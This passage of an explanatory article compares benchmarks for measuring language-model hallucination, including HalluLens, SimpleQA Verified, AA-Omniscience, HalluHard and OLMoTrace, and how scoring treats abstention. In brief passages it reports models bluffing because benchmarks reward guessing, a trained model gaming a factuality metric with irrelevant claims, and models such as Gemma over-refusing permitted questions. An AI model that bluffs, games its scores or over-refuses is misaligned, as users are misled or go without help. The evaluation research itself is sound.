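| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 71.0% | 42.3% |

Which model hallucinates least on the short questions depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model answered. Llama-3.1-405B was wrong least often when it answered, but it refused more than half the questions. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave the fewest wrong answers overall because it refused five questions in six, and it got only 8.7% right. GPT-4o rarely refused and got the most right, at 52.6%, but it also gave several times as many wrong answers as either Llama model. A user who can look things up elsewhere might prefer Llama-3.1-405B, while one who will check every answer might prefer GPT-4o.

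Most models were wrong more often on obscure subjects, those whose pages had low centrality. But the hallucination rate of Llama-3.1-405B stayed roughly level across the ten groups, perhaps because it refused more of the hard questions.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are weak evidence about current models. The newer runs are on open models of modest size. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) used the three tasks to compare ordinary language models, which write an answer from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in the whole answer over many rounds. One diffusion model, Dream-7B, began as a copy of the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B and was then trained further. Dream was wrong on 92.5% of the short questions it answered, compared with 89.1% for Qwen, and accepted 98.5% of the invented names, compared with 94.1% for Qwen.

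Guo and Tan tested models before instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests and to decline some of them. Bang and colleagues had tested Qwen2.5-7B after that stage. When it answered, it was wrong 85.2% of the time, about as often as in Guo and Tan's tests, but it accepted only 49% of the invented names. The two teams asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that instruction tuning changed the model's willingness to decline much more than its knowledge.

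### Do the tests match the definition?

None of the companies behind the 13 models has published its full training data, so nobody outside them can confirm that a particular Wikipedia page was included. The assumption is probably right for most pages, since Wikipedia is free, large and well written. A bigger problem is that an answer that disagrees with Wikipedia may still be supported by another document in the data, which is enough under Bang and colleagues' own rule. PreciseWikiQA can count such an answer as a hallucination anyway, because its answer key comes from one section of one page. An answer that agrees with Wikipedia is supported as long as Wikipedia was in the data, so the benchmark is right not to count it. Leaving grading mistakes aside, the reported hallucination rates are therefore upper limits.

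Dates cause a similar mismatch. The Wikipedia pages come from September 2023, so a model with more recent data could name the current holder of an office and be marked wrong. Bang and colleagues suggest that developers substitute a version of Wikipedia that matches their own training data, but outsiders would have to guess which version that is.

The three tasks also do little to separate hallucination from factuality. The Olympics example depends on a disagreement between the training data and the world, and none of the tasks is designed to create one. Wikipedia's answer to a short question is normally true, and an invented bookshop is missing from both the data and the world. Someone who rejected the distinction could use the same tests to measure factuality. Bang and colleagues found that SimpleQA, a set of short questions that OpenAI designed to measure factuality, ranks models much as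 PreciseWikiQA does. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions also draw on Wikipedia. Whether answers are checked against the training data or the world would matter more in a test of facts that change, such as sports records or the membership of a government.

Even if a fact was in the training data, a model may not have learned it. Bang and colleagues found fewer correct answers about obscure pages, although they assume that every page was in the data. They call any refusal to answer "false" because they reason that the model ought to know the answer. But if a fact appeared once among trillions of words and the model retained nothing of it, "I don't know" is the honest reply. The false refusal rate therefore mixes excessive caution with accurate reports of ignorance, and training a model to lower it might lead to more guesses.

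Kim and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot tell whether a fact was missing from a model's training data or the model failed to learn it. They propose a test that doesn't use the data, in which the evaluator follows up a wrong answer by asking the same question in about ten other wordings. If any of them produces the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge but used it inconsistently, which they call a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Labels based on ten wordings agreed well with labels based on thirty (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). More wordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on the knowledge that a model cannot reach.

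Distinguishing semantic illusions from confabulations gives a developer much of the diagnostic information that made the training data attractive as a reference. A better prompt may fix a semantic illusion, whereas fixing a confabulation probably requires new information. But the evaluator has to know the right answer to make this distinction, so the model's answers are still checked against the world.

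Tests with invented names avoid most of these difficulties but measure something narrower. Agnimo and colleagues, who use the task, note that it measures a failure to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements. Google's Gemma models, for example, refuse to discuss any medicine, real or not, and so get a perfect score of 0% on invented medicines. A Claude model, on the other hand, described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently say. That reply counts as a full acceptance, the same as a long and confident description would.

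A model can score well on invented names and still be unreliable about real things. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of the invented names, but nearly half of the answers it gave to questions about real people, places and works were wrong. Bang and colleagues observe that models with lower false acceptance rates tend to have higher false refusal rates, and think the later stages of training may explain this.

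### Searching an open training collection

Weng's objection that checking takes too many resources is now much weaker for some models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of this data for the exact wording of a model's answer. For the largest of the three models it covers, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

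The tool is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the collection, sorted by the text that begins there, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. If the whole phrase doesn't occur, the entries on either side of where it would be show how much of its beginning does. The tool therefore needs only one lookup for each position in the answer to find the longest matching phrase that starts there, and it runs the lookups in parallel. It keeps the phrases that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every twenty tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

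In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found those words in the training data and linked to the web page they came from, so a reader could judge how reliable the page was. No one outside OpenAI can check GPT-4o's answers this way.

It doesn't show whether the data support an answer, however, and the tool's developers warn against treating the matches as supporting evidence. A page debunking the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may contain that claim word for word. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, a phrase that must occur in thousands of documents about other people. The data may also support a claim in different words, leaving no long match to find.

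*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how well OLMoTrace finds the source of code snippets whose variables and functions have been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. Paraphrasing a sentence would presumably cause the same problem.

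Finding the documents that caused a model to give an answer is a separate problem. *TRAK* (2023) tests a method for this task, called fact tracing, on a model given extra training on a set of abstracts. The test checks whether the method can find the abstracts that express facts the model gets right only after that training. According to the OLMoTrace developers, methods that estimate the influence of individual training examples still take too much computation to use on trillions of tokens, so they settled for matching words. But an evaluator of hallucination doesn't need to know the cause, because under the HalluLens definition it is enough that some document supports the claim.

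An evaluator could apply that definition properly by taking a model with published training data, searching the data for documents about the subject of each claim, and having a person or an LLM judge decide whether any of them supports the claim. Developers of closed models could do the same privately, since OLMoTrace works for anyone who holds a model's full training data. Searching is now practical, at least for exact words, so judging is the larger obstacle. LongWiki uses nearly this procedure with Wikipedia alone, and its verdicts differed from those of human annotators on almost a quarter of the claims.

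## The case for checking answers against the world

Someone who asks which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics wants the right city. An answer of Tokyo doesn't help them, even if it matches the model's training data. Many evaluators therefore check answers against the facts and count the errors. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes hallucinations as "false outputs or answers unsubstantiated by evidence" and introduces a benchmark that tests whether short answers are correct.

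An evaluator who checks answers against the world doesn't need to see the training data, and the verdicts are closer to what most readers would expect. But the evaluator has to know or find the right answer, so the tests below either use questions with known answers or use a program to search for evidence.

### Short questions with one right answer

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season (25). For each question, at least two people supplied a web page that supports the answer. The answers should not change over time, so the answer key stays valid for years, but this rules out the question about the latest Olympics.

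Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, corrected the set at Google after finding wrong answers and a lot of repetition. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. They worked in six steps:

1. They kept only one question for each reference page, which left 3,095.
2. They removed questions that closely resembled others, which left 2,664.
3. They removed questions whose reference sites restrict how AI developers use their content, which left 1,855.
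4. They balanced the topics and the types of answer, which left 1,218.
5. They compared the answer key with the reference pages and with what search-equipped models found, and corrected or dropped the doubtful questions. This left 1,073.
6. They dropped the 73 easiest.

When the researchers had to choose between questions for the new set, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This keeps the test hard, but it puts those three models, and possibly closely related ones, at a disadvantage. That may be why GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored about four points lower on the new set than on the old one, while most other models' scores changed by less than two points.

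An LLM judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues gave it more tolerance for approximate numbers, so 8,333 now counts as correct for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, although the key has 8,282. They also told the judge to look only at the direct answer and to ignore other details unless they contradict the key. If the key is "Paris", the reply "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as correct, although both labelling rules that Valjakka and colleagues wrote out would flag it. A short-answer test measures whether the model gets the requested fact right, and any false details it adds mostly don't affect its score.

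Haas and colleagues tested 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 55.3% of its answers correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst, though it came first on Vectara's new documents two months later. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

All of these models answered from memory. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as web search get almost everything right, and they recommend the test only for models without such tools. The original SimpleQA is nearly as easy with search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which is close to the maximum because roughly 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong.

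This slightly complicates the argument that users care about truth. If the aim is to measure how often people receive false answers, the evaluator should test the product they use, and for many people that product can search the web. A closed-book score mainly measures what the model remembers, not the error rate of a chatbot with a search engine. The score still matters when search is switched off or finds nothing useful, and developers can reasonably track it.

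*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is another closed-book test, designed to penalise wrong guesses. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The original had 6,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, has 3,000, on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Most of the questions are private, but across 86 models, scores on the public questions had a correlation of 0.991 with scores on the rest, so outsiders can get a good estimate from the public sample.

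A model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis then publishes three figures:

```
accuracy           = correct / all questions

net score          = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
```

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy, at 79%, and the best net score, at 67, but not the lowest hallucination rate. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, tie for the lowest rate at 4%, and a much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next at 8%. The most accurate model can rank lower on hallucination because abstentions count differently in each measure.

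### How to score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks encourage models to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right earns an average of *p* points by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering always gives it a higher expected score if *p* is above zero. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 doesn't know Kalai's birthday, a random date still has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will tend to end up with models that bluff.

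Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the average gain from answering is

```
p − k(1 − p)
```

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a deduction of one point, the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. With a deduction of three, it needs to be at least 75% sure. The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a deduction of one. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same reason for the penalty, though it thought a speculative attempt could be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature.

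The incentive is real, but it can't fully explain why models guess, because models that face the same popular benchmarks behave very differently. In the research group Epoch AI's own runs of the test, reported on its page *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic evidently accepted lower accuracy on this kind of test, whether or not it intended to.

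Deducting points gives the developer a reason to let the model abstain. Reporting a hallucination rate is a different matter, because the result depends on the denominator. Take two invented models that each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | 40 | 25 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 55 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 44% | 56% |
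| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 31% |
| Net score | 10 | −5 |

HalluLens divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions attempted. Model A got 40 wrong out of 90 attempted (44%) and model B got 25 wrong out of 45 (56%), so A has the lower rate. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. There were 50 of these for A and 80 for B, so A's rate is 80% and B's is 31%. Both measures are called "hallucination rate", but they rank the same two models in opposite orders.

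The first figure helps someone decide whether to believe an answer the model has given. The second covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. A gave a wrong answer to four out of five of those, and B to fewer than one in three. B also gave fewer wrong answers as a share of all questions, but mostly because it answered few questions, like Llama-3.1-8B in HalluLens.

The same thing happens with real models. The figures below are from Haas and colleagues, except for the last two columns, which are calculated from the others.

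| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 46% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 65% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 57% | 28% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were wrong equally often when they answered. But as a share of all questions, including those they didn't answer, GPT-5 hallucinated more than four times as often. A journalist could report either result accurately and leave readers with very different impressions of the two companies.

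Under Artificial Analysis's metric, a model's hallucination rate goes up when it replaces an abstention with a correct answer, because the denominator shrinks and the number of errors stays the same. Suppose model B learned ten more facts and correctly answered ten of the 55 questions it had abstained on. Its rate would rise from 25 out of 80 to 25 out of 70, or from 31% to 36%, though it would be more useful and no less honest.

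This explains much of the current ranking. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Those errors make up more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, so its hallucination rate must be above 50%, even though a user would see a wrong answer to only about one question in eight. LFM3-1.7B's name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, far too few to store much specialist knowledge, so its hallucination rate of 8% probably comes from declining most of the questions. A model that declined all of them would score 0%. The rate therefore makes sense only next to accuracy, and Artificial Analysis publishes both. In its overall index of model ability, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%.

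SimpleQA handles abstention with a single score, also an F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The formula simplifies to

```
F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)
```

Each attempt makes the denominator of F1 larger, so a wrong guess lowers the score slightly. A guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6%, so any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right would raise its score on average. F1 therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

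Epoch AI, by contrast, has told every model since August 2026 that SimpleQA Verified is "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. It reports only the share of correct answers. This is sensible for comparing models' factual knowledge, because caution no longer makes a model's knowledge look smaller than it is. It also means that two organisations now publish SimpleQA Verified scores that measure somewhat different things.

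Epoch AI found that models declined 15% of the questions on average before it added the instruction, and less than 1% afterwards. If a few sentences in a prompt can remove nearly all abstentions, a benchmark's abstention rate may not apply to the same model in a company's product, where the prompt is different.

A penalty for wrong answers also works only if some signal distinguishes likely errors from likely correct answers. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, some based on the probabilities it assigns to its own words and others on whether it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied a lot between tasks and was often weak. They used small open models from 2023, so newer ones may do better, but a model given a reason to abstain may still be unable to do so on exactly the right questions.

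### Longer answers, one claim at a time

Most people also ask models for things that have no single right answer, such as a biography or an explanation of a disease. Evaluators can't write an answer key for these in advance, so they usually split the model's answer into atomic claims and look for evidence on each, as LongWiki does with Wikipedia.

Three earlier systems established this method. FActScore, introduced by Min, Krishna and colleagues in 2023, splits generated biographies into claims and measures what share Wikipedia supports. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) came a year later, together with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers. It replaces Wikipedia with Google. As Fan and colleagues describe it, SAFE works as follows:

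1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query and reads the short extracts that Google returns. It does this five times, using the earlier results to write each new query.
3. The model decides whether the results support the claim.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changes the first step by extracting only claims that a search could verify, because a long answer usually also contains advice, opinions and other material that nobody can check. Vague statements therefore no longer lower an answer's error rate by adding to its total number of claims.

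Fan and colleagues think SAFE has two problems today. First, Google returns extracts of only a few lines, so SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is in a table or a footnote, and it may accept a false claim if the extract is ambiguous. Second, the LongFact prompts have become too easy because they cover subjects that many web pages describe. They say models in the GPT-5 family can get their error rate on LongFact down to about 1% without search.

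One way to make the test harder is to cover more kinds of work. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) has 10,923 prompts in nine domains, including programming, scientific attribution and summarization. An automatic verifier for each domain splits outputs into small units and checks each unit against a suitable source of knowledge. Ravichander and colleagues used these verifiers to check about 150,000 outputs from 14 models. Error rates varied greatly by domain, reaching 86% of claims even among the best models.

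HALoGEN also sorts errors by probable cause. In a type A error, the model has probably misremembered something in its training data. In type B, the data were wrong, and in type C, the model made something up. The categories are meant to recover the diagnostic information that attracted Bang and colleagues to the training data, while still scoring answers against outside knowledge. But the nine domains include summarization, where the verifier has to use the supplied text as its reference, so an average over all nine would combine faithfulness with factuality. Ability may not carry over between kinds of task either. Fan and colleagues note HALoGEN's finding that larger models generally hallucinate less when a task calls for an answer, but not necessarily when the right response is to refuse.

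### Conversations with citations

Fan and colleagues made their benchmark, HalluHard, harder by choosing specialised questions and asking for sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question as the user. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

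For the first three subjects, a program then checks the claims in stages:

1. A language model extracts claims together with their citations, and the program picks up to five from each answer at random.
2. Another model writes search queries for each claim, for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. The program opens the sources in full, including PDFs, and keeps the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
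4. An LLM judge decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If the answer to either is no, the claim is a hallucination.

The fourth step checks whether the cited source supports the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have passed this claim. In a small test, the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

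Coding answers rarely cite anything, so a judge with web search reads each answer as a whole. The judge flags any answer that installs or imports a package that doesn't exist, or calls a function that doesn't exist. The table shows selected results from February 2026.

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
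| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |

These models are no longer the best available. Search made SimpleQA's short questions almost trivial, but here the best result with search was still a hallucination rate of 30%. Search didn't help in every case. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on coding, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions. The average needs careful reading because it combines a hallucination rate per answer for coding with a rate per claim for the other three subjects.

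A hallucination rate of 60% also doesn't mean that 60% of the claims were false. A true statement about a drug counts as a hallucination if the model cites a reference that doesn't exist or doesn't support the statement. Fan and colleagues intended this. They follow HalluLens in defining hallucination as output that neither the prompt nor the model's learned knowledge supports, and they treat a correct citation as evidence that the model is drawing on a real document. Their benchmark belongs with the factual tests mainly because its judge consults the web rather than the training data.

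For the research questions, reference failures and content failures were also measured separately. Without search, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed on the reference and 83.9% failed on the content. With search, those figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, search reduced reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content failures only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Search largely stops models from inventing papers, but it is less effective at stopping them from misreporting what papers contain. This is partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may never have read the papers they cited.

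Summary tests are also supposed to catch a model misreporting a source available to it. Fan and colleagues nevertheless doubt that tests on supplied text measure a tendency to hallucinate, because success depends so much on whether the model obeys an instruction to use only that text. HalluHard has a similar problem, because the model must follow an instruction to cite its sources, but the judge's check is more demanding than whether the model followed that instruction.

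Hallucination rates changed as conversations went on, which a test with only one question per conversation would miss. On the subjects that require citations, the rates rose. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later, apparently because the model built on its earlier mistakes as if they were correct. In coding, the rates fell, since the later questions were usually narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

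More reasoning helped less consistently. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

HalluHard's main score does not reward abstention, because an answer that makes no checkable claim adds nothing to the numerator or denominator. Fan and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and made more errors on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where an obscure paper has left a few traces, enough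 to prompt a guess, while an invented paper has left none. If they are right, tests with invented names, such as the one in HalluLens, leave out the cases where models are most likely to guess.

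## Can claims be checked against the world well enough to score models?

Vectara chose to test summaries because it considered it impossible to determine whether an arbitrary answer is a hallucination. SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and HalluHard nevertheless score answers that models give from memory. How far those scores can be trusted depends on several obstacles. A few prevent a claim from being judged at all, but most only make evaluation more expensive or limit the questions an evaluator can ask.

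### Claims that nobody could settle

An evaluator who finds no support for a claim has not shown that it is false, because no collection of evidence is complete. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) estimate how often this happens in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, and collected answers to each from two language models drawn at random from a pool of eleven. A program split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims, searched the web for each claim, and kept up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including government sites, newspapers and listed companies. Three professional annotators read the pages and labelled the claims.

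The annotators found support for 48.6% of the claims and evidence against 13.1%. Another 9.1% were opinions or other statements that can't be true or false. They could neither confirm nor refute the remaining 559 claims (29.2%). The search found pages for all but two of the 1,913 claims, so nearly all of the 559 had pages that didn't settle whether the claim was true.

What an evaluator does with those 559 claims makes a large difference to the error rate. Leaving out the opinions, the figures are:

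| Treatment of the unsettled claims | Share of claims counted as wrong |
|---|---|
| Left out | 21% |
| Counted as errors, as in LongWiki | 47% |
| Counted as correct | 14% |

The obvious remedy is to report unsettled claims separately, and the only drawback is losing a simple headline figure. Some of these claims were probably knowable. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDFs and every site outside their list, so a specialist with access to a library and an afternoon to search might have settled quite a few.

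The choice of evidence matters even when the method is otherwise the same. *FactAlign* (2024), which presents a training method meant to make long answers more accurate, replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE to save money. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. *FactAlign* concluded that the change had very little impact, but the correlation was weaker for unsupported claims, which are what a hallucination score counts. A high correlation also doesn't mean that two checkers find similar numbers of errors, because a checker that always finds twice as many as another still correlates with it perfectly.

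In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five such training methods, including FactAlign. Switching the source of evidence or the LLM judge changed the results more than any of the methods did. Factuality scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same checker using the same evidence.

A checker's search sometimes misses evidence that exists. In LongWiki, this happened for 15.4% of the claims that annotators reviewed, though the verdict was still right for 6.8% of all reviewed claims. The other 8.6% or so, with both missed evidence and a wrong verdict, made up a little over a third of all the wrong verdicts. Better search would help Bang and colleagues' checker, but most of its mistakes had some other cause.

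### What counts as a claim

Before a program can check an answer, it has to split the answer into separate claims. A claim such as "she won it again two years later" can't be checked until it includes the person, the prize and the year, so programs rewrite claims to make sense alone. The rewriting can add something that wasn't in the answer. *TriQua* (2026) compares several splitting methods on whether their claims make sense alone and whether the original text entails them. VeriScore did best on the first measure but had lower rates on the second. Some of the errors that a checker attributes to a model may therefore come from the program that split the text.

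Splitting too little, by contrast, lets unsupported details through. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a checker that tended to mark a claim with several parts as supported when the evidence covered only some of them. A claim that the Harbour Street clinic opened in 2012 and has 60 beds might pass because a page confirms only the year.

A program must also decide which claims to check. Answers can include examples and hypotheticals, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating these as checkable claims can penalise a model unfairly. VeriScore addresses this by filtering out unverifiable claims, but it does not filter for relevance. Only a quarter of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected answered the question or stated part of the answer. About 65% were supplementary and 9% were irrelevant. If a model is asked whether an ambulance is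 free, wrongly says that it costs money, and adds ten true details about emergency numbers, its error rate is only one in eleven even though it got the question wrong.

Models trained on such scores can learn to exploit this. One of the methods Amatya and colleagues reproduced rewards any claim the evidence supports, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained claims irrelevant to the prompt. When the researchers excluded irrelevant claims from the scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

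Labelling each claim's importance to the question is a workable fix. Niwa and colleagues had two further annotators relabel 50 claims, and their importance labels matched the originals on 96%. Judging whether a claim is worth checking at all seems harder. In a pilot for *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators agreed 77% of the time on whether claims were scientifically worth checking, with a kappa of only 0.29.

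### Facts that change and facts in dispute

Niwa and colleagues classed 46% of their questions as having answers that can change, such as whether the Apple Vision Pro has a Formula 1 app. An annotator's label from February and a program's result from October may differ and both be correct. To account for this, Niwa and colleagues attach a date to each label and give that date to the checker. SimpleQA avoids the problem by leaving such questions out.

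Rules can also vary by place. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. If an answer key also left out where a rule applies, those answers would count as correct.

Dates don't help when experts disagree. In the pilot just mentioned, annotators also judged whether claims were factual, using a survey article and search results as the reference. For the arts and humanities, their raw agreement was 73%, but raw agreement can be high by luck when most claims get the same label. Their kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.06, where 0 is chance-level agreement. More searching can't produce a single right verdict on a question that the evidence leaves open. An evaluator can leave such questions out or score something else, such as whether the answer describes the disagreement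 fairly.

### Mistakes in the answer key

TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and for years researchers used it as a standard test of truthfulness. Bang and colleagues examined the cases in which Llama-3.1-405B disagreed with its key. They used the most common version of the test, in which the model never writes an answer. A program calculates how probable the model finds each of several prepared answers and selects the one with the highest total:

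```
score(answer) = log p(word 1 | question)
              + log p(word 2 | question, word 1)
              + log p(word 3 | question, words 1 and 2) + …
```

A false answer can score higher than a true one because its wording is closer to the way the model usually writes. Bang and colleagues concluded that more than 200 items scored as wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct.

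They also let the model write full answers and found problems with the answer key. According to the key, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, which some published research disputes. The key's answer about where in Asia "weed" is legal covers only recreational use, and it was out of date for a while because Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the test came out. The key's answer to who said "sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" is that nobody knows. Llama answered that people often attribute it to Freud, without solid evidence that he said it, which was counted as wrong although it is arguably the better answer.

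SimpleQA had fewer problems of this kind, but enough to matter. Haas and colleagues checked the answer key against other sources for the 1,218 questions they had left. They dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer, and 44 more because the sources didn't agree on a number to within 5%. Together these were 12% of the questions, not counting those they could correct. After all the repairs, including a new tolerance for approximate numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.0% to 58.4% with no change to the model. That 4.4-point increase is larger than the 3.3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on the finished test.

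Faulty answer keys are more a reason to edit carefully than a reason to avoid checking facts. A small team can review a thousand short questions by hand, and only has to do it once if the answers don't change.

### Leaked questions and hard questions

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well by recalling the answers. Bang and colleagues believe this has happened to TruthfulQA. They cite earlier work on contamination but don't measure how much it raised the scores.

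Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason, and PreciseWikiQA generates new ones for every evaluation. Even with new questions, the hallucination rates in PreciseWikiQA had an average standard deviation of only about one percentage point over three runs. With 5,000 questions, a few unusually easy or hard ones make little difference.

A bias remains if evaluators choose questions because models get them wrong, as Haas and colleagues did. In their last step alone, removing the 73 easiest questions took Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 58.4% back down to 55.6%. Such a score is good for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often Gemini is wrong in ordinary use, because few people ask questions like how many games a particular basketball player appeared in eight years ago. Estimating that would require sampling the questions people really ask and checking the answers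 without an answer key. Niwa and colleagues started from rumours that had circulated, which is closer to real use, but their error rate of 21% applies only to questions about rumours.

### Answers that differ from one day to the next

Most benchmarks ask each question once or a few times. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark it launched in 2026, fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on five criteria:

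- whether the claims are accurate
- whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- whether the information is current
- whether the answer stays the same over time and across different wordings
- whether information about democratically important questions is balanced

For the first report, staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current. In a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

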